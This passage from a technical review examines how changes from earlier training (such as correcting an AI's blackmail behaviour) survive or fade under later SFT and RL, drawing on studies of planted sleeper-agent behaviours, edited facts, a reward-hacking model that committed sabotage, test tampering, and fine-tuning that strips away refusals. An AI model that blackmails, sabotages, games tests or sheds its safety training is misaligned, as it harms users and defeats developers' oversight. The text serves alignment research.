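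Critics say that a deliberately trained behaviour may be unusually durable because the model is trained on many thousands of examples with the same unmistakable cue, whereas a natural flaw would probably develop from scattered examples with no single cue. The Llama replication gives this some support, since more training on the planted behaviour generally made it harder to remove. Hubinger also allows that a narrow planted behaviour may be harder to change through fine-tuning than a general one.

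Another objection is that a model that has learned to recite deceptive reasoning may store it quite differently from one that comes to deceive in pursuit of its own goal, and gradient descent may remove one more easily than the other. Critics argue that if researchers trained a polite model to be rude, and it stayed polite whenever a certain tag appeared, nobody would conclude that training cannot remove politeness.

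Hubinger accepts that models with planted behavior differ from models that develop it naturally, but says nobody can predict which kind's behavior would be more durable. The *Sleeper Agents* model was based on Claude 2 and was bad at scheming: it made up numbers for its calculations and then got the arithmetic wrong. Such a clumsy strategy would presumably be easier to remove than a competent one, so the behavior might be more persistent in a more capable model.

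Hubinger replied to the objection about mechanism that the experiment reproduced the important step. Changing the written reasoning changed what the model did, so the behaviour depended on the reasoning. Many people had expected training to remove the deceptive reasoning, since a model can behave well without it. This happened in the small models but not in the largest ones. That partly answers the reverse objection, because the reasoning survived even on the training prompts, where safety training could have removed it directly. But it does not show that reasoning a model had developed by itself would also survive. Hubinger called the results the best evidence available in 2024, though not definitive, and wanted to repeat the work with deception that had arisen more naturally.

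Planting can also damage a model in ways that make it a poor stand-in. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with planted decision rules. These models' conversation scores were 86% of the original model's, and a judge could often tell their reasoning from the original's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* raises a similar concern about activations. However, much of the damage disappeared when Wang, Bau and Wallace planted the same rules with DPO instead of SFT, so planting need not cause all of it. They did not test whether the damage affects how long models keep their behaviour.

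The strongest evidence that an effect can remain only in some situations comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, which still committed sabotage in agentic tests after chat training, although nobody had trained it to do so. The case isn't fully natural, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, a model trained on 80 real environments known to be hackable. It misbehaved in pursuit of reward but stayed aligned in tests without a clear grader. So a behaviour can become conditional without anyone deliberately training it to be, although this result doesn't show whether the behaviour would persist through later training.

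Together, these experiments make it likely that safety training can leave a natural flaw in place in situations the training doesn't cover. They don't provide a usable estimate of how often this happens, because the durability of planted flaws varied so much, even among models meant to be alike.

The dispute matters less for a developer's own targeted changes, because those are also planted. The main difference is that corrective training against blackmail isn't tied to a single cue, so its effect may fade more gradually across kinds of situations.

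### Testing inside and outside the later stage's data

A developer should therefore test a change on inputs like those in the later stage and on inputs unlike them, and report the two results separately. For the programming stage in the running example, the first group would be coding tasks in which the model has a chance to blackmail someone. The second would include the fictional office from the corrective training and ordinary conversations. The developer should run every test on both the corrected model and the unchanged one.

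Matched pairs of prompts help show what an effect depends on. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. They then asked each test question in two versions, one plain and one about the sea. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. Wang, Bau and Wallace likewise recommend measuring a planted behaviour on the same inputs with and without its trigger.

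To use pairs like these, a developer must know the cue, which may be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models to take on a Hitler persona under a system prompt telling them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, the persona almost never appeared. It appeared under the original prompt, but often also under a prompt telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters. Dubiński and colleagues suggest making standard tests as broad as possible, or using tools that look for likely cues in the structure of the training data.

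A developer who needs a single figure should weight each type of scenario by how often it comes up when people use the model, not by its share of the test. In the invented example at the start of this section, the retained effect was 1.5 points on a test with 5% agentic scenarios. If half of a product's use were agentic, the same two models would differ by 15 points.

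## Which later training data erase an effect

How much of an effect survives also depends on what the later data contain. For the developer who trained blackmail out of a model, unrelated data might be programming tasks, and data that overlap with the correction might be office tasks that give no occasion for blackmail. Ambiguous data would show good conduct that fits both the motive the developer taught and some other motive. Contradictory data would show blackmail succeeding. A natural hypothesis is that a small amount of contradictory data erases more of the effect than a large amount of any other kind.

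A rough formula shows how content and volume combine. Let f be the log-odds of the trained behaviour on some test input, and L_i the loss on the i-th of N later examples. While the model has changed only a little,

change in f ≈ −η Σ ⟨∇f, ∇L_i⟩ = η N c

where c is the average push per example, positive if the examples support the behaviour and negative if they oppose it. Volume and content multiply, so 8,000 examples that each push the behaviour up by 0.01 units have less effect than 164 that each push it down by 1. Pushes from unrelated examples mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows more slowly than N. Examples that the model already predicts well have almost no gradient, so adding more of them does little.

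### Unrelated data

The cleanest measurement is of a very small change, the effect of training on a single document. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of Olmo 2 1B with a few thousand new documents swapped in, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. The documents came in matched pairs, and a coin flip decided which of each pair the model trained on. The unchanged model for comparison was the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same seed and otherwise identical data.

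Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates had kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of midtraining, more than 40 billion tokens later. Banaei and colleagues then gave both models the full official post-training (SFT, DPO and two rounds of RL), and 89% of the average effect survived. Neither stage had much to do with any particular document, so contradiction probably does not explain the difference. Midtraining is usually longer than post-training, and its learning rate was high when the early documents were inserted. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 21% covers only early documents and the 89% covers all of them.

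Facts that researchers edit into a model's weights are often more fragile. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited up to 10,000 facts into several models, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions. The table shows how often edits worked after fine-tuning on commonsense questions, for 100 edits made with MEMIT, a method that writes facts into chosen layers.

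| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full-weight fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |

The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so they don't explain these differences. LoRA weakened the edits more than full-weight training did in the first two models, but far less in the third. Edits were also weaker when more were made at once. With 10,000 edits, GPT-J's edit success rate fell from 96.6% to 66.5% after LoRA.

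Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, removed everything related to the edited facts from the later data. Models still lost edited facts more often than facts from pretraining, which they recalled about 80% of the time both before and after fine-tuning. But each edit had put a false fact in place of a true one that the model had been very sure of. The true answer may have remained in the weights from pretraining and returned once fine-tuning on unrelated data weakened the edit.

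The two studies disagree about how to protect an edit. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and found that the edits lasted as well as facts learned in pretraining if fine-tuning changed only the layers after the 40th of 48. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the layers they had not edited removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer. If some of those unedited layers came before the edited ones, fine-tuning would have changed the input to the edited layers, which might explain the disagreement.

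Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit lost more of its edits than MEMIT. AlphaEdit is designed to preserve what the model already knows by storing new facts in directions that existing knowledge does not use. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite these directions without penalty. This explanation is incomplete because, in full-weight training, a direction that the new data never activate receives no gradient, which should protect it. Either the fine-tuning questions did activate those directions, or changes in other layers disrupted the edits.

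Facts implanted by training on synthetic documents might last longer than facts implanted with AlphaEdit. In *Believe It or Not*, models edited with AlphaEdit rarely used a new fact in related tasks and often dropped it under scrutiny. Models trained on synthetic documents used the fact in code and estimates, and defended it through a four-turn debate and long reasoning. They were more likely to give up facts that clash with basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. However, these tests changed only the prompt. One could test persistence by implanting the same facts with both methods and then fine-tuning all the models on the same unrelated data.

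### Harmless data and lost refusals

The best-known effect to be erased by accident is the refusal of harmful requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) credits them with first showing that fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, makes a chat model refuse less. Ten deliberately harmful examples were enough to break a model's safeguards. Soon afterwards, Simon Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo a model's safety training for under $200.

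The harmful examples fit the contradiction hypothesis, but the harmless ones are harder to explain. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposals. One is that pretraining used so much more data than safety training that further training quickly pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Others are that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, or only a small share of the weights. Another line of work attributes the erasure to a few unusual examples in the harmless data, whose gradients oppose those of the safety training.

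Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this last idea in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on small sets of harmless examples, selected because they conflicted most with safety, because they conflicted least, or at random. All three sets damaged refusal about equally. After training on only 100 examples, compliance with harmful requests rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

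This counts against both large volume and contradiction, at least contradiction as measured by gradients. But none of the examples contained a refusal, so they may have taught the model to start every reply by answering. That habit could compete with refusal on a harmful request even if no single example conflicts much with the safety training.

Guo and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a narrow connection near the model's output, which small updates easily disturb. Their evidence is a matrix built from gradients,

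F = (1/N) Σ g_i g_iᵀ

where g_i is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing the i-th harmful request. Its largest eigenvalue measures how strongly a small change to the weights can affect refusal. In one part of the last layer, this value rose 11.2-fold after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for the science questions.

However, some of that rise would occur whatever the cause. For a simple choice between refusing and complying, where p is the probability of refusing, the gradient of log p equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. It is therefore tiny when the model almost always refuses and grows as refusals become rarer. Harmless data still seem to mask refusal more than they erase it. A few safety examples could restore refusal, which is stronger evidence that the knowledge behind it survives. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase also cut harmful compliance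 by 50%, without any training.

### Overlapping data

The simplest way for later training data to overlap with the old data is to repeat some of it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that this significantly reduced forgetting of general web text. A shared format may help too. Wen and Zhang made edits with ROME, a method that changes one layer, and the edits lasted best when the later data were different facts written in the same sentence pattern. But overlap can also do harm. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists similarity between fine-tuning and safety data among the causes of lost refusals. Similar data act on the same features and can either strengthen or weaken them.

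In Plaut's experiment, an agent works with simulated tools on 144 tasks. Each run used 72 tasks for both safety and helpfulness training and kept the other 72 for testing. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's metformin dose but doesn't specify the new dose. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg and updated the record. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be. Other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety, and separately for helpfulness.

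Plaut used DPO to train four models on one score and then on the other, and defined persistence as

persistence = (Y_SH − Y_H) ÷ (Y_S − Y_H)

Y is the safety score, and the subscripts list the training stages in order, S for safety and H for helpfulness. The top line is the retained effect. The bottom line compares safety training with helpfulness training rather than no training, so the 84% is not quite a retention ratio.

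On average, 84% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training at both strengths of the DPO anchor, with individual models ranging from 64% to 105%. Only 11% or 4% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training, depending on the anchor's strength. The most recent training stage therefore does not always erase the effects of the earlier one. Plaut argues that the anchor cannot explain the 84%, since safety training also used an anchor and still changed the models much more than helpfulness training did.

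Across all the training sequences, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on both scores at once produced a model that also fell near that line, even though the data included attempts that scored well on both. Training on the later data therefore reversed only a little of the earlier change.

Plaut suggests that a safety-trained model may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so the second stage would change it little. The helpfulness training may also just have been weak. Its strength is hard to judge because the untrained models already scored about 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness. The study covers one benchmark, with three seeds and LoRA throughout.

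### Ambiguous data: the ship-dispatch experiment

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines and colleagues built a task in which they could control what the later data showed. The model acts as a dispatcher in a fictional sea-trading world and assigns each voyage to one of several crews. It has two possible motives: profit, which means hiring the cheapest crew, and following a charter. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has the skill and any speciality the voyage requires and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties. None of these rules involve cost.

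Researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on the same amount of text about dispatchers who maximise profit. A control copy was trained on the same amount of unrelated text. All three then received the same general instruction training, followed by 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous version of these examples, the charter and profit always favoured the same crew. The test used assignments where they favoured different crews.

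After training on identical ambiguous examples, the charter model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The control chose the charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest 55%. So the documents had determined what the models learned from these examples.

Training on the ambiguous examples seems to have brought out the effect of the charter documents as well as preserving it. Before that training, 26% of the charter model's answers and 57% of the control's were unusable. When either model did pick one of the two crews at issue, it chose the charter's crew about 70% of the time, so the documents made almost no difference to that choice until the models were trained on the examples.

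More charter documents strengthened the effect under ambiguous training. The table gives the percentage of the smaller Gemma 3 12B's choices that followed the charter. In the last two columns, 164 of the 8,192 examples favour profit instead of being ambiguous.

| Midtraining tokens | Charter model, ambiguous | Control, ambiguous | Charter model, 164 for profit | Control, 164 for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
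| 1 million | 18% | 21% | 7% | 9% |
| 5 million | 39% | 29% | 7% | 8% |
| 19 million | 49% | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| 50 million | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |

Using fifty times as many tokens made a large difference when the later examples left the motive unclear, but almost none when 2% of them favoured profit.

Later data can also fail to demonstrate part of a change. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew, and two of them never determined the correct choice in the later examples. After 8,192 examples that all followed the charter, even the control, which had not trained on charter documents, had learned the other five rules almost perfectly. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two undemonstrated rules 53% of the time if it had trained on charter documents and 19% if it had not. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced documents containing worked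 examples of those two rules with the same amount of general description.

In a second setting, models learned an invented programming language, Python 4. Fine-tuning them on programs that used four of its rules then made them follow four other rules less often. The absence of a feature from a program may count as weak evidence against that feature, so data that do not seem to address an earlier change might still weaken it.

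The training method also mattered. In the earlier comparison of SFT with RL, which used Gemma 4, the charter model's lead without written reasoning was much smaller after RL than after SFT. However, the lead after SFT is 34% in the paper's text but only 20 points in its full results (40% against 20%), so RL may have removed less of the lead than the text implies. With written reasoning, the charter model's moderate lead shrank slightly after RL.

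### Contradictory data: 164 examples

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of GLM-4.5-Air's 8,192 ambiguous examples with ones that contradicted the documents. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%. The control model shows how much of this change the 164 examples would have caused anyway. Each cell gives the percentage of choices for the charter's crew, then for the cheapest crew.

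| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 favour profit | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The charter model's lead over the control fell from 53 points to 8. The profit model's lead over the control in profit choices stayed at 37 points (92 − 55 before, 46 − 9 after). The contradictory examples shifted the profit model and the control equally, so they did not weaken the effect of the profit documents. Baines and colleagues write that 164 examples can reverse either motive, but the profit model still chose profit slightly more often than the charter.

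Even the charter effect did not quite vanish in GLM-4.5-Air. The charter model's lead over the control fell from 2.7 to 1.0 in log-odds, so over a third of it remained. The effect did vanish in Gemma 3 27B, where the charter model followed the charter only 5% of the time after the contradictory examples, compared with 10% for the control. Almost every figure comes from a single training run, so an 8-point or 5-point gap could be chance. The 77-point fall is much too large to be chance, and similar falls occurred in all three main models.

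The charter model's stated beliefs hardly changed. With or without the 164 examples, it scored about the same on a quiz about the charter, and its answers still gave the charter's rules when asked how to pick a crew and expressed a preference for rules over profit. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the change. In Gemma 3 27B, a test-time reminder to follow the charter that only named it did not help significantly, but giving the model the full rules did.

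A balanced mixture also weakened both motives. When 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous, most of the documents' effect disappeared. The examples favouring each side contradicted each other as much as they contradicted the documents, so a developer cannot protect a change just by balancing the later training data.

### Contradictory data: bad medical advice

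OpenAI has tested whether the effects of RL on good conduct survive later harmful training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with realistic conversations, in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk. A baseline model had the same amount of RL on the usual data alone.

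The trait model scored 0.607 on new conversations of this type, against 0.406 for the baseline. It also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, with an average gain of 9.1 points. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the reward made the difference.

They then fine-tuned the trait model on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. For comparison, they did the same to a model trained without RL. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

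| Test | Change in the model without RL | Change in the trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The trait model lost nearly as much as the other model on health, where the bad advice directly contradicted the earlier training. It lost much less outside health, and the gap between the models on general misalignment shifted by 0.28 in its favour. Contradictory data can thus undo a behaviour on the subject they cover while leaving related behaviour mostly intact.

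This experiment does not show that the beneficial traits caused the resistance, because the trait model also went through a lot of ordinary RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this RL might entrench good behaviour by itself. They could test this by fine-tuning the matched baseline on the same bad advice.

A separate experiment on resistance to prompts did use the matched baseline. An instruction to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health and mental health tests from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait model's average fell only from 0.455 to 0.336, although both models responded about equally to an instruction to give careful guidance. This is better evidence for the trait training, but the prompts did not change the weights, so the experiment does not show whether the traits would survive later training.

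### Contradiction against volume

The dispatch experiment most strongly supports the idea that contradiction matters more than volume, since 164 examples did more to erase the effect than 190 million tokens of documents did. Similarly, refusals in the models of Glass and colleagues partly returned after SFT in which only about 0.1% of the examples showed a refusal.

But the 164 examples may have been powerful for reasons other than contradiction. They were also the only examples that showed what to do when the charter and profit conflict, and they had the same format as the test. Training on 164 examples favouring the charter also had a large effect on the control model, which had no trained motive to contradict. It raised charter-following from 37% to 77%, which is most of what the charter documents achieved with ambiguous examples. In Gemma 3 27B, the same number of examples took the control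 to 85%, higher than the 75% that the documents achieved.

Other cases fit the hypothesis less well. Edited facts and refusals can disappear after training on data that does not mention them, and the effects of single documents fade after training on billions of tokens of other text. Plaut's agents, by contrast, mostly remained safe after training that favoured a competing goal. How the developer made the change also matters. Feng and colleagues' models scored almost equally on music but forgot different amounts of it after the same chemistry training.

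Later examples that contradict the fine-tuned behaviour usually weaken it the most per example, provided that they resemble the situations in which the developer wants the behaviour. Unrelated data can still weaken it more in total if there is enough of it, if the learning rate is high, or if the original change was fragile. The developer in the blackmail example should therefore search the programming data for rewarded threats or coercion, since even a handful of such examples may matter. Even if the search finds none, the developer still needs to test the model after training.

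The dispatch experiment also doesn't show whether the number of contradictory examples matters or their share of the total. Baines and colleagues kept the total at 8,192, so the number and the share changed together. Adding 80,000 more ambiguous examples to the same 164 contradictory ones would separate them. If the charter model still chose profit, that would mean the number matters, and diluting bad examples with other data would be a poor defence.

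## When the later stage is reinforcement learning

Before an SFT stage, a developer can search the data for examples that contradict an earlier change, but this isn't possible before RL because the model writes its own answers during training. The reward then determines which answers become more likely. RL's effect on the earlier change depends largely on how often the model shows the trained behaviour during RL, and on whether the answers that show it score better than the rest.

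### Selection among the model's own answers

Suppose the corrective training gave the model a habit of asking itself, before acting, whether anyone would object, and that this habit appears in half of its answers to programming tasks. GRPO samples a group of answers to one task, scores them, and gives each an

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

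Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In a hypothetical group of eight answers, four pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and four fail and earn 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. The table shows three ways the habit could be distributed across the group.

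| | With the habit | Without the habit | Average advantage with the habit | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit goes with success | 3 pass, 1 fails | 1 passes, 3 fail | +0.5 | More common |
| Habit makes no difference | 2 pass, 2 fail | 2 pass, 2 fail | 0 | No systematic change |
| Habit goes with failure | 1 passes, 3 fail | 3 pass, 1 fails | −0.5 | Rarer |

The reward depends only on the tests, but in two of the three cases it changes how often the model considers other people. The last case could happen if the answers that didn't consider other people passed by tampering with the tests.

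In SFT, if 10% of the example answers show the same habit, training pulls its rate towards 10%, whether the model started at 50% or 1%. A habit that makes no difference to success can therefore disappear in SFT because whoever wrote the examples did not have it, whereas RL puts no direct pressure on such a habit.

RL also does little to introduce a behaviour that the model lacks. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces why reasoning models write "Wait" in the middle of a solution. When the base model did not already do this, applying RL directly to it raised accuracy but did not introduce the word. Midtraining or training on reasoning traces did. RL then changed how often the model used the word, and the change depended on the training recipe and on how the model used the word when RL began.

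This limit is weaker over a long run than at a single step, because each update changes what the model samples next. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol rewrites and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model then solved held-out problems. Over many rounds of reweighting, a model may thus come to give answers that it would hardly ever have given at the start.

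### The pressure on a trait

A simplified model shows how fast a trait should spread. Treat every possible answer as having its own probability, which each update multiplies by exp(η × advantage) before rescaling the total to 1. If p is the share of answers with the trait and A_T is their average advantage, then

change in p ≈ η × p × A_T

The average advantage over all answers is zero, so A_T alone determines whether the trait gains or loses. In the first row of the table, p and A_T are both 0.5, so with η at 0.01 the trait gains a quarter of a percentage point per step. Real models share weights between answers, so the formula is only approximate.

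Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for such questions called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during RL, so that developers can act on the cause of a misaligned trait. Apollo Research argues that the discussion has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments, and that quantifying them would make them easier to compare and test. The paper reports empirical tests of the framework across RL pipelines.

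Measuring such a pressure requires comparing answers to the same task. For example, the habit might appear in 80% of answers to easy tasks and 20% of answers to hard ones. If 90% of the easy-task answers and 10% of the hard-task answers pass, whether or not they show the habit, then with equal numbers of each, answers with the habit pass 74% of the time and those without it 26%. GRPO would still neither reinforce nor discourage the habit, because it subtracts the average reward of each group of answers to the same task.

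Even within one group, RL can reinforce a trait that doesn't help earn reward. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so a useless phrase is reinforced along with the good solution it happened to accompany. *Inherited, Not Invented* compares this to the accidental reinforcement that B. F. Skinner described in 1948. However, the paper also drew specific predictions about RL from how human languages change, and most of them failed in its data. To find out whether a trait itself earns reward, a developer could rewrite some answers without it and score them again.

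For blackmail, the formula has a more basic limitation. If no programming task gives the model a chance to blackmail anyone, p is zero throughout the stage and the reward can't select for or against blackmail. The blackmail rate can still change, because training on the programming tasks alters weights that the model also uses in the fictional office. A developer has to test for this spillover separately because the reward records don't measure it.

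### How a lead can widen and then close

When a trait does appear, selection has a simple effect on its log-odds:

log-odds after t steps = log-odds at the start + η × t × (A_T − A_N)

where A_N is the average advantage of the answers without the trait. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes RL in similar terms. A pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes its own selection, and the model's prior tendency towards the pattern also affects how likely it is in the end. The essay notes the resemblance to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts a prior.

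Under this formula, RL adds the same amount to the log-odds of the changed and unchanged models, as long as the trait is equally useful to both. The earlier change is then fully retained in log-odds, but the gap between the models in percentage points can change considerably. The next table shows this for a changed model that starts at 50% and an unchanged one that starts at 1%, with η at 0.01 and the gap between A_T and A_N held at 1, as in the first row of the earlier table.

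| RL steps | Changed model | Unchanged model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 200 | 88% | 7% | 81 |
| 500 | 99% | 60% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.4 |

A developer who stopped RL after 200 steps would report that it had amplified the effect, while one who stopped after 1,000 steps would report that the effect was gone. Both would be right about their own runs, but neither would have found anything that preserves or removes the change, since the reward favoured the trait at a constant rate throughout.

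The head start matters most when the behaviour is rare without the earlier change. A third model that starts at 0.01% would have reached only 1.5% after 500 steps. The research group Geodesic illustrates this kind of "rich-get-richer" process in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, and on that basis argues for studying the alignment of the checkpoint that goes into heavy RL.

The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. Lai and colleagues (November 2026) found that clean RL can amplify a planted behaviour from near 0% to between 40% and 98% on training inputs. A low rate before RL is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour will stay rare, particularly when the RL stage is long. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose RL stage generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 attempts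 would appear about 1,000 times in a run of that size.

### What a short run can establish

Because a full RL stage is expensive, a developer might first try 20 steps. In the invented example, 20 steps add only 0.2 to the log-odds, which moves the changed model from 50% to 55% and the unchanged one from 1% to 1.2%. A test with a few hundred scenarios would probably not detect either increase. The developer might then conclude that the earlier change survives RL, when the test would have shown only that the first steps of RL do not immediately undo it.

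The answers from those 20 steps are more informative than the final scores. With 64 tasks per step and eight answers per task, the changed model produces 10,240 answers, about half of them with the trait. The difference between A_T and A_N then has a standard error of about 0.02, so the developer would learn with near certainty whether the reward favours the trait. In the unchanged model, only about 100 answers have the trait, which raises the standard error to 0.1, but this is still small compared with a difference of 1.

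A short run therefore shows the direction of the pressure at the start but not the end point, because the pressure can change as the model learns. For example, if the model discovers at step 300 that it can tamper with the tests, a habit that had correlated with success may begin to correlate with failure. The developer could repeat the measurement at later checkpoints, since scoring attempts that the run has already produced takes almost no extra work.

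### Forgetting after RL and after SFT

The argument so far implies that RL should disturb unrelated behaviour less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL did disturb general abilities less. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. In each case they trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO on the same prompts. The GRPO reward depended only on success or failure.

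They then tested abilities that the new task did not involve, which for the language models included general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. A gentler run usually both learns and forgets less, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run would have shown little. They instead trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method reached. The RL models' scores on the older abilities stayed nearly unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT models reached similar accuracy only by losing older abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss.

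Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal looked for a quantity that would predict the loss. The size of the weight changes did not do so consistently. What worked was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log [ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

The sum runs over possible answers y. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when the trained model almost never gives answers that the starting model often gave.

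A hypothetical example shows why two equally accurate models can differ so much on this measure. A question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. RL rewards A and B equally, so their probabilities rise by the same proportion. The SFT examples happen to use only B.

| | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (correct) | 60% | 85% | 1% |
| Answer B (correct) | 10% | 14% | 98% |
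| Answer C (wrong) | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from the starting model | 0 | 0.78 | 3.25 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the SFT model has moved four times as far from its starting point as the RL model. If A is a solution written in the style that the corrective training taught, RL has kept that style and SFT has almost removed it.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea in a small network that learned to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. A curve based on KL alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL together, compared with 71% in the language models.

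The researchers also worked out which correct labels would move the small network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did, and SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. RL's advantage in preserving old abilities therefore seems to come from the source of its training answers, not from any special power of RL. A developer could get much of the same advantage by choosing SFT data close to what the model already writes.

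In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and RL again caused less forgetting than SFT. Lowering the learning rate for SFT reduced forgetting, but the models then failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

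In their controls, RL still caused little forgetting when they varied other parts of the method, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so on-policy data appear to matter most. But training on correct answers collected once from the starting model was not enough, because the model soon moved away from the policy that produced them. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially and takes less computation than full RL, where the model keeps generating answers throughout training.

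Chen and colleagues also describe a case in which the result reverses. They represented a model as a bell curve over possible outputs and trained it towards a new peak, using one objective that corresponds to SFT and another that corresponds to RL. Once both versions had learned the new peak equally well, overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under the SFT objective and by 0.70 under the RL one. When the starting model had two peaks, the RL objective moved the spare peak to the new target and left the old one largely intact, while the SFT objective reduced overlap with the old peak by 0.12. They argue that real language models are more like the second case, which is plausible for broad abilities but less obvious for a narrow change trained on a few million tokens.

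Both papers mostly concern abilities the models had before the new training, such as answering general knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, but their measure of forgetting averages the results with those for other subjects. A targeted change to behaviour may also affect the reward, in which case RL will act on the change directly. In Baines and colleagues' dispatch experiment, when the models wrote no reasoning, the charter documents retained less of their effect after RL than after SFT. The general finding therefore does not guarantee that a particular change will last longer under RL.

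### Attention heads before and after

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the difference inside a model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that mattered for answering chemistry questions. They replaced heads' activity with the same heads' activity on a slightly different question, and learned a mask to select only the heads whose replacement was needed to change the answer.

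This method picked out 297 heads in the original model, or 51.6% of the total. The RL model's set contained about 68% of those heads, and the SFT model's contained about 52%. The RL model also forgot less than the SFT model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that RL preserves more of the original circuit, whereas SFT concentrates the new skill in fewer heads.

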